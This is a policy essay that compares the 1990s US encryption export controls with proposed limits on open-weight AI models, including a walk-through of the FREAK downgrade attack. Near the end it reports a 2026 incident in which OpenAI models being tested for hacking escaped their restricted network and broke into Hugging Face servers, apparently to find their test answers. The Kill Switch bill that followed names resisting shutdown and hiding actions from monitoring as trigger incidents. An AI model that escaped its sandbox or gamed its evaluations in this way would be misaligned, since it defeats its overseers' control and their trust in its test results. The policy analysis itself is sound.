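Alexander advises waiting for smaller attacks before arguing for restrictions because he thinks the public hates to prepare for threats but readily reacts, or overreacts, once one has struck. He cites the September 11 attacks, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in. He concludes that people who foresee a disaster should use their political influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first small shock, which he calls a foreshock, would be too late.

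He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking with open models, because he expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits and then a ban long before the internet collapses. He argues that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing would first kill two people instead of one, and the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything". He also argues that supporters of open models are strong and convinced they are right, so campaigning against them would use up influence and fail.

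Alexander thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough.

The dispute depends on how often small attacks happen and how long the dangerous interval lasts. If they happen once in five years on average, the chance of at least one within a year is about 18 percent. If AI doubles their frequency, as Alexander half expects, the chance rises to 33 percent within one year and 70 percent within three. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why his reply needs a long interval as well as more attacks. Investigators would also have to recognise that AI had helped, which is harder when the attacker ran an open model at home.

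His step from doubling to a thousandfold increase fits poisons better than contagious diseases. A poison that works twice as well kills about twice as many people. An infection that passes to 0.9 people from each case dies out after a handful of cases, but at 1.8 it can spread through most of a population, so the first doubling could cause the disaster. A wave of computer crime may well lead to limits on models that are good at hacking, but it need not lead to limits on models that are good at biology, which can be different models.

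Irreversibility weakens Alexander's case less than it first appears to. A ban that follows a foreshock cannot recall the models already published, but those would be the ones that made attacks only somewhat worse. He notes that people who hold an open model can use it but cannot build the next generation from it, since that takes the resources of a large laboratory. He also puts the best open models about six months behind the closed ones. He presents that gap as a warning period for AI that escapes human control, and it would serve equally well for misuse. Six months is long enough to test a closed model and block the publication of a similar open one if the legal power already exists, but very short if legislators still have to create that power.

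Bostrom doubts that governments act in time even when everyone can see the danger. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the risk and, by his account, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Protection may be needed soon after a threat becomes clear, and he says it could be needed even before then if people can plausibly deny the danger or officials cannot explain it without spreading dangerous information. Alexander cites the response to the September 11 attacks as one example of overreaction, but even those attacks did not bring back the encryption controls.

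Alexander expects a shock large enough to frighten everyone to cause a panic and a general ban. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Supporters of open models therefore have a reason to accept narrow rules early, because a frightened legislature may otherwise write much broader ones hastily. Bostrom makes the same argument about surveillance, that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis.

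Governments could also prepare without restricting anything yet. They could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents, and pass a law that allows them to stop a release only if a test produces a defined result. In Sunstein's terms, this would secure an option to restrict releases later. Bostrom similarly proposes that states build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that building it would bring some of the harm of using it, because a later government could switch it on.

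## Why the encryption controls were dropped

The defenders' third premise is that the encryption controls were dropped because their burdens outweighed the harm they prevented. A control can prevent little harm either because the thing it restricts is not very dangerous or because it fails to keep that thing from dangerous people. The greater danger of AI helps the defenders only if the encryption controls were dropped because encryption was not dangerous enough.

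### What officials said in September 1999

At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), officials spent much of their time denying that they had given in to the technology industry. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said a news report was "completely wrong" to claim that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the industry. He said his department had written the first draft of the new policy because it had more at stake on computer networks than anyone else and needed strong encryption itself. He also refused to call the change a relaxation. The old rules had varied by country, industry, trading partner and key length, and he thought such complexity led to mistakes and security risks.

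Nobody at the briefing claimed the old warnings had been exaggerated. Attorney General Janet Reno said the new policy would mean that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption". She hoped existing legal powers would be enough to cope, and asked Congress to fund an FBI centre that would help police get at encrypted evidence. She and Steinberg also said American companies would be able to compete with foreign ones.

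Officials have an obvious motive for describing a forced retreat as a choice. Industry, journalists and, later, one of the people at the briefing gave other explanations for why the controls were dropped.

### Foreign products and lost sales

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the controls had become untenable. In *Four Pillars Down*, it asked how anyone could have stopped software from spreading over the internet when foreign companies were also selling encryption.

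The best evidence on foreign supply came out three months before the announcement. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be, on average, as good as American ones.

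Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that the administration consulted about the new policy, paid part of the survey's cost. The survey also counts products rather than customers. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. So strong encryption was available from foreign makers, but most foreigners were still buying American programs that lacked it.

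Industry feared that this would not last. In 1998 a committee advising the Commerce Department pointed to Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It came to hold half the European market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. American companies could therefore lose a whole line of business because one component was weak.

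But foreign supply alone cannot explain the timing. Researchers had been counting foreign products since 1993 and had already listed 656 by December 1997. President Clinton knew of the argument from foreign supply in 1996 and rejected it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, his administration made the foreign-availability provisions of export law inapplicable to encryption. Over the next three years, the number of foreign products grew, and trade over the internet made losing customers to them more expensive.

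### Congress, the courts and foreign governments

By 1999 the SAFE Act, a bill to lift the export controls, had more than 200 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, where 218 votes are a majority. Three House committees had approved it. Two others, Armed Services and Intelligence, had approved much more restrictive versions, and the administration was threatening a veto.

In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, published the day after the announcement, the journalist Declan McCullagh (1999) doubted that the bill had forced the administration to relax the controls, because opponents in the Senate could easily have blocked it. He considered the presidential ambitions of Vice President Al Gore, who was in Silicon Valley at the time, as an explanation, but thought technology executives cared more about other issues, such as taxes on internet sales. He also noticed that the law Reno was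 proposing would have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence in court without revealing how it had been decrypted. That would have been valuable to the agencies, but the administration planned to relax the controls by regulation whether or not Congress passed the law.

The bill may still have mattered even though it had no prospect of becoming law. Hamre objected to it because it would have ended the government's review of products before export and the reports on where they went afterwards. The administration's policy gave up most of the limits on key length but kept the review and the reports, and Congress then took no further action on the bill. The administration seems to have conceded early enough to save part of the system, though no official described it that way. Not everyone in Congress was satisfied. Godwin (2000), in *Rendering Unto CESA?*, describes Representative Curt Weldon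 growing visibly angry as officials explained the new policy twelve days later.

Court defeats explain less of the change. A federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, but other federal courts had upheld the controls. Bernstein's case was also about publishing source code, whereas the September policy mainly freed commercial products. The clearest concession on source code came in the rules of January 2000, after companies and privacy groups criticised the administration's draft. The ruling may have influenced that concession, but a right to publish source code would not have allowed Netscape to sell its stronger browser in Germany.

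Foreign governments had meanwhile undermined the policy that was supposed to make export controls unnecessary. The administration's 1996 plan was for a worldwide system of key escrow, which required other countries to take part. But in 1997 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and European Union ministers both favoured looser controls and letting users choose their own encryption, according to *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999). The report was published by GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the controls. The same advisory committee that described Brokat also complained that some foreign officials were telling customers every American product had a back door.

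Yet foreign governments accepted some controls on what their companies sold abroad. In December 1998 the United States and the 32 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export rules, agreed to review exports of mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. An earlier rule had exempted such software. The worldwide escrow system, however, never appeared.

### The National Research Council's 1996 report

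A different explanation is that officials came to accept that encryption did more good than harm. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* had given officials this argument in 1996. Congress had asked for the study in November 1993, and the Defense and Commerce Departments paid for it.

The council is part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its 16-member committee was hard to dismiss as a lobby for either side. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired it. Ann Caracristi had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman had helped invent public-key encryption. Others came from Citicorp, AT&T Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation. Thirteen members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy without it.

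The committee weighed the privacy of individuals, the secrets of businesses, the safety of systems such as banking and the power grid, and the needs of police and intelligence agencies. It held that encryption serves security as well as privacy, because it prevents crimes such as the theft of trade secrets by foreign companies and protects the nation by keeping intruders out of the power grid. The committee also accepted that some criminal investigations would suffer badly and that American intelligence would probably collect less from foreign communications.

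It concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run because governments could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. Either finding alone supports looser controls, since a government should not want to stop a technology that does more good than harm, or spend much trying to stop one that will spread anyway.

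The committee was firmest about a domestic ban on encryption without escrow, which it called "largely unenforceable". Millions of people already used such products. Anyone could encrypt a message before putting it through an approved device, or download a program from a foreign website. Police might struggle to prove that a file was encrypted, since compressed files look much like encrypted ones.

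But it did not recommend abolishing export controls. It would have:

- allowed easy export of products with 56-bit keys, if the maker gave the government full technical details, including source code where necessary;
- allowed stronger products to go to approved foreign companies that agreed to supply decrypted information on a lawful request;
- kept the embargo on hostile states, "now or in the future".

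The controls that remained would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. The committee also chose 56 bits because foreigners who bought moderately strong American products would be less trouble to American intelligence than foreigners who bought very strong ones from other suppliers. According to the report's *Executive Summary* (National Academies Press), the government should try key escrow on its own communications but stop pushing it on everyone else, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the police's most serious problems.

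The 1999 policy went well beyond this advice on key length, so the report cannot be the whole explanation. But the administration kept versions of two of the committee's safeguards, the technical review and the embargo.

### Swire's explanation, and where he stood

Peter Swire spoke at the 1999 briefing as the administration's chief counselor for privacy. Thirteen years later, Swire and Ahmad acknowledged that the causes of the reversal were open to debate. They list lobbying by companies and privacy groups, Gore's campaign, and the growing belief in both parties that foreigners would supply strong encryption if Americans did not. They also think PGP's spread made the controls look increasingly futile to members of Congress. But Swire himself thinks the controls were dropped mainly because it became clear over time that an open network such as the internet could not work without strong encryption,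 and that no technical fix would let the police in while keeping criminals out.

The second point drew heavily on a 1997 critique of key escrow by eleven encryption experts. They observed that the United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement organisations. Within hours of a request from any of them, an escrow system would have to check the officer's identity, confirm the court order, find the right key and hand it over safely. An impostor could exploit each step, and the store of keys would attract thieves.

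Swire sees the Defense Department's change of mind as central. By his account, the NSA's concern for surveillance prevailed at first, but the department then realised how much it depended on the internet, and it did not want to rely on foreigners for its encryption. The NSA ended up isolated in the arguments between agencies. Hamre also said that Defense took the lead, but he told reporters that the entire national security establishment supported the new policy, which conflicts with Swire's claim that the NSA was isolated.

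Swire knew the process from the inside because he had chaired the White House working group on encryption, but he was not a neutral witness. In 1997, before the reversal, he helped draft an open letter in which thirty law professors attacked the proposed limits on encryption within the United States. Google, Intel and Microsoft helped fund the 2012 article. An official who argued for a policy may also tend to remember that it was adopted on its merits. Swire did not have the senior role either, since Steinberg told reporters that he and John Podesta had led the high-level review for two years. Still, Hamre's remarks at the time show that the Defense Department was making Swire's argument in public before Swire wrote his history.

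### What had changed since 1996

Several of these causes worked together, and the record does not show how much each contributed. It does help assess the premise, because whatever caused the policy to change in 1999 had probably changed since 1996, but the harm that officials expected from encryption had not shrunk. In July 1999 Reno was still warning of a "rising threat" from criminals' use of encryption.

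The controls became more burdensome and less effective. The number of internet users was growing towards 400 million, and companies, banks and the armed forces needed to protect what they sent. More foreign encryption products were becoming available, and PGP was free to download. In the terms used earlier, C had risen and e had fallen, while H had stayed about the same or grown.

Still, the controls might have been kept if H had been much larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encryption threatened 100 units of harm. In 1996 the controls prevented a fifth of it at a cost of 15, a net gain of 5. By 1999 they prevented only a tenth at a cost of 30, a net loss of 20. If encryption had threatened 1,000 units, the 1999 controls would have prevented 100 at the same cost and been worth keeping.

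If the harm had been catastrophic, the government probably would not have abandoned all of the controls in 1999. Even for the lesser harm it expected, it kept the embargo on seven countries, although those countries could buy from foreign suppliers or download PGP. But if e had fallen to a fiftieth of one percent, so that the controls prevented only 0.2 of the 1,000 units in that example, greater harm would not have saved them and would more likely have pushed the government towards stricter ones. Swire and Ahmad report that the FBI wanted limits on encryption at home partly because it doubted that export rules could stop American software from leaking abroad. A leak that threatened mass death would have made the FBI's proposal much harder to resist.

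The other question is whether the controls would have survived if they had been enforceable. Some of the rules that survived were ones the government could enforce. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three remaining elements: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern. All three depend on companies that the government can find and punish, rather than on stopping downloads. The National Research Council had similarly judged the controls reasonably effective for hardware but much less effective for software.

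But the government also gave up controls that it could enforce. In July 2000 it stopped treating government buyers differently from other buyers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. Sales to the French government were as easy to trace as sales to the Chinese government, but less worrying. Enforceability therefore cannot explain every decision to keep or drop a control.

Better enforcement would have made the controls more effective but also more harmful to ordinary customers, because the same rule that kept strong encryption from drug traffickers kept it from banks. If the National Research Council was right that widespread encryption did more good than harm, perfectly enforced controls would have done more damage than poorly enforced ones. The FBI and the NSA would have disagreed, and if the controls had worked, they might have resisted dropping them for longer.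 It is hard to believe they could have done so indefinitely while the Defense Department itself needed products with strong encryption.

The premise is therefore only partly right. The costs of the encryption controls did come to exceed the benefits, but the record suggests this happened because costs rose and enforcement weakened. The greater harm AI could cause does not remove either problem, though it does mean a government could reasonably accept more cost and leakage.

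### Whether the controls bought time

The encryption controls had some effect before 1999, so they were not a complete failure. The National Research Council found that they had a "nontrivial impact" on the spread of encryption around the world. They also left Americans with fewer strong products to choose from.

Foley adds that American companies had little reason to develop strong encryption that they could not sell abroad. Meanwhile, foreign companies built their own versions from published American research. The controls thus delayed the day when ordinary programs encrypted everything by default, but they hardly hindered anyone who looked for a strong cipher.

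It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption first stopped American police from reading a wiretap in 2012, long after the government had lifted most of the controls, so habit and inconvenience must also have slowed its spread. It is also unclear whether the agencies used the time well. The National Research Council had urged them in 1996 to develop new techniques, but in September 1999 Hamre was still saying that they would need to do so and promising money in the next budget. Secret work may have been further along than he could disclose.

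### Foreign AI models and the gap of a few months

Foreign supply is at least as serious a problem for limits on open-weight AI models as it was for encryption controls. China's Kimi K3 is one example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on tests of hacking skills.

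A purely American control on AI would in one respect start from a weaker position than the encryption controls did. In 1996 foreigners still mostly bought American software, whereas Chinese open models already account for most of the usage among the top models on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so its customers are not typical, but they show that many developers will switch to Chinese models.

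A ban on American open models could delay the spread of a dangerous skill by less than the four-month gap, or not at all. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January and a Chinese laboratory publishes an open model with the same skill in May. The ban helps only if an American developer would otherwise have published such a model before May. If the strongest open models are Chinese anyway, the ban delays nothing. The United States could even lose some influence, as the National Research Council feared would happen if foreign companies came to supply the world's encryption.

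Limits on closed models are different. If the developer in the example restricts the dangerous skill from the start, attackers go without it until May, or until August if the gap is seven months. There was no close parallel in the 1990s, because encryption programs ran on users' own computers and nobody could switch them off. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, the cut-off was effective and took only hours, but it also shut out legitimate users.

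AI also has fewer suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in at least 67 countries, and a competent programmer could write a strong cipher from published mathematics. Building a leading AI model takes a large laboratory and many specialised chips as well as published research. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore cover most of the supply, whereas key escrow needed the cooperation of dozens of governments. Chips are also hardware, which the National Research Council thought export controls could contain.

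Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, though, they can be copied like any software, and the lag between closed and open models matters only until an open model is good enough to be dangerous. An attacker needs only a model with the right skill, just as a criminal in 1999 needed only a cipher the police could not break. Controls on closed models can delay access to each new skill by some months. The value of that delay depends on whether defenders use it to repair their software and prepare medicines, and on whether the laboratories that publish open models, most importantly the Chinese ones, agree to test them first.

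## Why the September 11 attacks did not bring the controls back

The United States lifted most of its encryption controls twenty months before hijackers killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. Within two days of the attacks, a senator called for government access to encrypted messages, but he gave up about five weeks later. Since the attacks did not bring the controls back, it seems the controls had not fallen only because too few people feared mass harm.

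### Gregg's proposal

Judd Gregg of New Hampshire was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that funded the Justice Department. On 13 September, in the Senate debate on a spending bill, *H.R. 2500*, Gregg (2001) said he had once asked Louis Freeh to name the FBI's most significant problem. Freeh had more or less answered that it was drug lords' and terrorists' use of encryption. Gregg wanted manufacturers to help officials get the keys, with probable cause and under a court's oversight. He said the industry had refused, mostly for competitive reasons.

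Six days later, Gregg (2001) proposed in *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* to use the American market as leverage against foreign supply, which had weakened the controls of the 1990s. A company that sold encryption anywhere in the world would have to meet American demands for access if it wanted to sell anything in the United States. This might have worked on a foreign company with American customers, but it could not have worked on a free program such as PGP, which had no sales to lose.

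Gregg said he had a proposal but published no text, and reports of it differ. eWeek's *Escrow* describes a plan in which users would hand a copy of their keys to the government or a trusted third party. According to the summary of Krebs (2001), in *Techies Urge Senator To Drop Encryption Key Plan*, Gregg wanted a quasi-judicial body to write rules requiring back doors. Both versions are closer to the Clipper chip's key escrow than to the old export licences.

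Senator Judd Gregg's plans for an encryption bill kept changing. On 18 September his office said he had no plans for one. Three days later McCullagh (2001), in *Sen. Judd Gregg is drafting anti-encryption legislation*, relayed a report that he was preparing one. On 26 September Reuters' *Opening Encryption 'Back Door' Problematic* (2001) reported that he was trying to put key access into the government's anti-terrorism bill. By mid-October he had said he would not introduce a bill, according to EPIC's *Cryptography Policy*, which lists a Wired headline of 17 October, "Senator Backs Off Backdoors".

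### What Congress passed instead

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The final version had passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. Smith, Seifert and colleagues (2002), in *The Internet and the USA PATRIOT Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, describe what the law changed for investigators who work online:

- One court order now let them record the addressing information of internet traffic, meaning who contacts whom, anywhere in the country. Before, they had needed an order in each jurisdiction, and it was unclear whether the power covered computers at all.
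- One warrant now let them search stored electronic evidence, such as email, anywhere in the country.
- Internet companies could now be made to reveal how a customer paid and which network addresses the customer had used.

The Act did not require anyone to build in access to encrypted messages or to deposit a key.

Encryption came up again in the *Domestic Security Enhancement Act of 2003*, a second act that the Justice Department drafted in secret. The Center for Public Integrity, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the draft and published it in February 2003. According to The Register's *Ashcroft proposes vast new surveillance powers* (2003), it contained the first federal criminal penalties for using encryption. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully encrypted something in the course of a federal felony would have faced up to five more years in prison, or ten for a repeat offence.

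Critics feared that the provision would cover almost any crime committed online, because web browsers encrypt purchases automatically. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times in *Activists Alarmed by Measure Aimed at Blocking Encryption* that someone could get five extra years in prison for dodging two dollars of tax. The law professor Orin Kerr doubted that it would lengthen sentences much, and suggested that the department might hope to deter people who believed it would. The department never sent the draft to Congress.

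The proposal was much milder than the controls of the 1990s, since it punished criminals who encrypted and left everyone else free to make, sell and export any cipher. Even supporters of free encryption had accepted the idea. The SAFE Act, the bill to lift the export controls, would have forbidden mandatory key escrow but also, according to the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act*, penalized using encryption to hide a felony. John Ashcroft, the attorney general in 2003, had opposed controls as a senator and introduced a similar penalty in 1998.

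### Why access to keys got nowhere

Investigators did not find that the hijackers had relied on encryption. Late in September, Ron Dick, an assistant director of the FBI, told reporters that his agents had located hundreds of the hijackers' emails, sent 30 to 45 days before the attack from personal computers and places such as public libraries. *How the terror trail went unseen*, in the German online magazine Telepolis, reports that none of the emails was encrypted and that agents could read them once they had found them. Johnson (2001) gave the same account in USA Today, in *Hijackers' e-mails sifted for clues*. The finding covered only the messages investigators had, and they were still examining at least two laptops.

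Gregg's proposal would not have helped with al-Qaeda's code words or its unencrypted calls. The group had simpler ways than encryption to hide its meaning. According to Telepolis, al-Qaeda members called Osama bin Laden "the director" and used an Arabic word for baby food to mean a bomb. A government with every encryption key would still have had to interpret these words. Bin Laden and his staff also spent nearly 40 hours on an unencrypted satellite phone between 1996 and 1998, and the authorities failed to piece the network together at the time.

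The missing link probably does not explain everything, because the Justice Department seems to have made its choice before the public knew about the emails. On 19 September Gregg expected the department's request for new powers within a day or so. HITB's *New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely* (2001), a copy of a San Francisco Chronicle report, says the request did not mention encryption. Officials may already have known privately what the emails looked like. But Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, gave another explanation in the report, saying that the Bush administration had watched Clinton's struggle over encryption and would not repeat it.

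Businesses had also come to depend on encryption. CCIA (2001), a trade association of computer and communications companies, cited a survey of 500 business-technology professionals from just before the attacks, in which almost half the companies encrypted data they stored or sent. Schneier (2001), in *Efforts to Limit Encryption Are Bad for Security*, argued that the country needed more encryption because more and more of its critical infrastructure was going digital, an argument the attacks had strengthened.

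Foreign encryption products were as easy to get as they had been in 1999. Representative Bob Goodlatte, who had fought for the SAFE Act, said anyone bent on misusing encryption could buy it from "hundreds of foreign sources" or write it. The industry also resisted, as it always had, but its opposition was hardly necessary because no other lawmaker publicly backed Gregg, and several of the legislators who had opposed the old controls were still in Congress.

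Finally, the Patriot Act gave the agencies much of what they could have hoped to get from encryption keys. Its powers to see who contacts whom and to collect stored email suited the hijackers' messages, which were readable and held by internet companies. These powers were less useful against suspects who encrypted everything, but few did in 2001, judging by the courts' wiretap reports.

Nobody can say how much each of these reasons mattered. Zimmermann thought a bill "ready to go right after the attack" would have had a better chance. The mood of that autumn supports him, since some representatives complained that they had too little time to read the Patriot Act before voting on it. But the government already had something close to a finished bill, which the FBI had largely drafted in 1997 to ban encryption without a back door. The Justice Department could have revived that bill but chose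 not to.

### Fear without a link

September 11 is therefore good evidence against a simple version of the defenders' argument, in which greater fear of mass harm would have been enough to save the encryption controls. Fear was intense in early October, when newspapers were still counting nearly 6,000 people dead or missing, about twice the true number. Congress was willing to pass almost anything the government asked for, but the government did not ask it to restore the controls.

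The episode is much weaker evidence about a control that rests on a proven link between the tool and the harm. The harm a tool adds is (u − 1) × p × H, where p is the yearly chance of a disaster without the tool, H is the size of the disaster, and u is the factor by which the tool multiplies that chance. The attacks raised everyone's estimates of p and H, but they did not raise u for encryption. Suppose officials had expected 100 deaths a year from terrorism without encryption, and after the attacks expected 1,000. If encryption raises the chance of a successful attack by a quarter, the deaths it adds rise from 25 to 250, and a control becomes ten times as valuable. If encryption does not raise that chance, it adds no deaths under either estimate.

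If the FBI had found that the hijackers coordinated everything through PGP, Gregg would have had a far stronger case and might have won. But terrorists could still have evaded the control by downloading free software, so the finding would have answered only one of the objections. Opponents of AI limits can fairly cite 2001 against anyone who argues only from the size of a feared disaster, but not as evidence that a legislature would, or should, ignore a model that had demonstrably helped someone kill thousands of people.

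Some British politicians linked encryption to the attacks anyway. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, told the BBC that "we knew that terrorists were going to use this" and blamed campaigners for the defeat of his earlier plan for access to keys. By then the FBI had said that it had found no encryption.

### Later demands for access

A later attack had a closer connection to encryption. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI could not open an iPhone that one of them had used. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing the passcode. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. Encryption had obstructed the investigation, though it had no known part in the killing. Even so, as Deeks notes, the administration sought no new law, and it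 declined to endorse a draft bill by Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein that would have made companies turn over readable data when a court ordered it.

Other governments have gone further. A 2016 British law lets ministers order a company to remove encryption it applied itself. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud storage from British users after reports of such an order. Australia has been able to make companies build new means of access since 2018, although Schneier wrote in 2024 that it had apparently never used the power. European Union governments have argued since 2022 over a plan to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse, and in November 2025 they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

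None of these demands followed an attack on the scale of September 11. They came when encryption was becoming standard on phones and messaging apps and police could name investigations it had blocked. Such evidence accumulates slowly, but it has sustained the demand for access for a decade, whereas Gregg's proposal lasted five weeks.

### The response to the break-in at Hugging Face

The AI break-in of July 2026 killed nobody, but the technology's role was clearer than encryption's role in the September 11 attacks, because OpenAI's models carried out the break-in themselves.

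According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI models with the usual filters switched off, on machines that could connect only to a server for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that server's software, worked their way through OpenAI's network to a computer with internet access, and then used stolen credentials and further flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They had apparently inferred that the answers to their test might be there. Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* reports that some people suspected OpenAI of careless engineering or of seeking publicity.

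Congress reacted quickly. OpenAI disclosed its models' part on a Tuesday, and by that Thursday, 23 July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, there was a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would apply to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to:

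- keep the technical ability to suspend users or shut a model down completely;
- report serious incidents within 15 days;
- obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security, or pay up to $20 million a day.

A company could appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Incidents that could trigger an order include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.

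Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits around the same time, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Senator Mark Warner had called for the NSA to test powerful models before release even before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in strengthened an existing campaign.

The events of July 2026 seem to fit Alexander's prediction better than the aftermath of the 2001 attacks does. He predicted that a first shock would set off a reaction. But a bill is easy to introduce, and Thubron thought this one's passage was "far from guaranteed". The Trump administration had also warned that strict rules could weaken the United States against China, much as opponents of the encryption controls had warned about foreign suppliers.

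But the break-in was a loss of control, not misuse. Nobody set out to attack Hugging Face, and the bill centres on what it calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. A shutdown order suits that problem because the developer wants the model to stop as much as the government does, whereas in misuse someone wants the attack to succeed. The bill might still cover some misuse. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the sponsors also had in mind models without sufficient safeguards, and that they cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models as a sign of the danger. Those controls are weak evidence of the danger, since EFF and R Street had disputed the grounds for them.

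A shutdown order would not stop a criminal running an open-weight model because, as HotHardware points out, downloaded copies cannot be switched off remotely.

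## Who gains security from encryption and from open model weights

A control can reduce danger but also take protection away from people, and that loss counts toward C, the total harm and expense the control causes. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the US government approved a new public cipher for its own use, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and private companies also adopted it widely. According to NIST, the federal agency that sets technical standards, AES now protects classified data, bank transactions, online shopping and social media apps.

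### Why encryption favours the defender

Adding one bit to a key requires almost no extra computation from its owner but doubles the work of anyone who tries every key. A bank, a hospital, a dissident and an embassy can all use the same cipher and get the same advantage. Criminals can also use it to hide their messages or to run ransomware, but neither use weakens anyone else's encryption, because each user's protection depends on a separate secret key.

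NIST estimated in 2018 that AES had produced about $250 billion in economic benefits over 20 years. Schneier (2018), in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit*, said he had no idea how to begin assessing the study. A year later he posted figures, in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), that put NIST's costs at $127 million. NIST was judging its own work and relied partly on a survey, but even if its estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would be nearly 200 times what it spent.

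The government valued encryption more after a Chinese state-backed group, Salt Typhoon, broke into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. SiliconANGLE's *US urges use of encrypted messaging apps following Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a senior FBI official joined CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in urging Americans to use encrypted messaging apps. CISA then told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Tells Officials, Politicians to Ditch Regular Calls and Texts* (2024). The FBI had earlier criticised this kind of encryption for hiding criminals and terrorists, and TechTarget notes that it had asked for a version police could open. Recent wiretap figures show that the bureau had real grounds for complaint, but a way in for the police would also have been a target for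 Salt Typhoon.

### What the weakened ciphers cost

Two flaws that researchers disclosed in 2015 show how the export controls damaged security. In the 1990s, when American companies could export only weak encryption, Netscape designed the protocol that secures web connections. The protocol therefore let a browser and a server agree on the best cipher both could handle, including deliberately weak "export-grade" ones. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, but the weak ciphers stayed in the software.

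The first flaw, FREAK, involved RSA, a public-key method whose export version had keys of at most 512 bits. RSA keys need to be much longer than those of ordinary ciphers, because an attacker breaks one by splitting a large number into its factors and does not have to try every key. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains the attack:

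1. A browser asks a server for a strong RSA connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser accepts the key because of a bug, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything that passes between them.

The researchers factored a key in about seven and a half hours, on rented computers that cost $104. Factoring a new key for every visitor would have been impractical, but many servers made one weak key when they started up and used it until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and reuse the result. Of the 14 million sites with certificates that browsers trust, 36.7 percent accepted export-grade keys. These sites included those of the NSA, the White House and the tax service, and the FBI's page for public tips.

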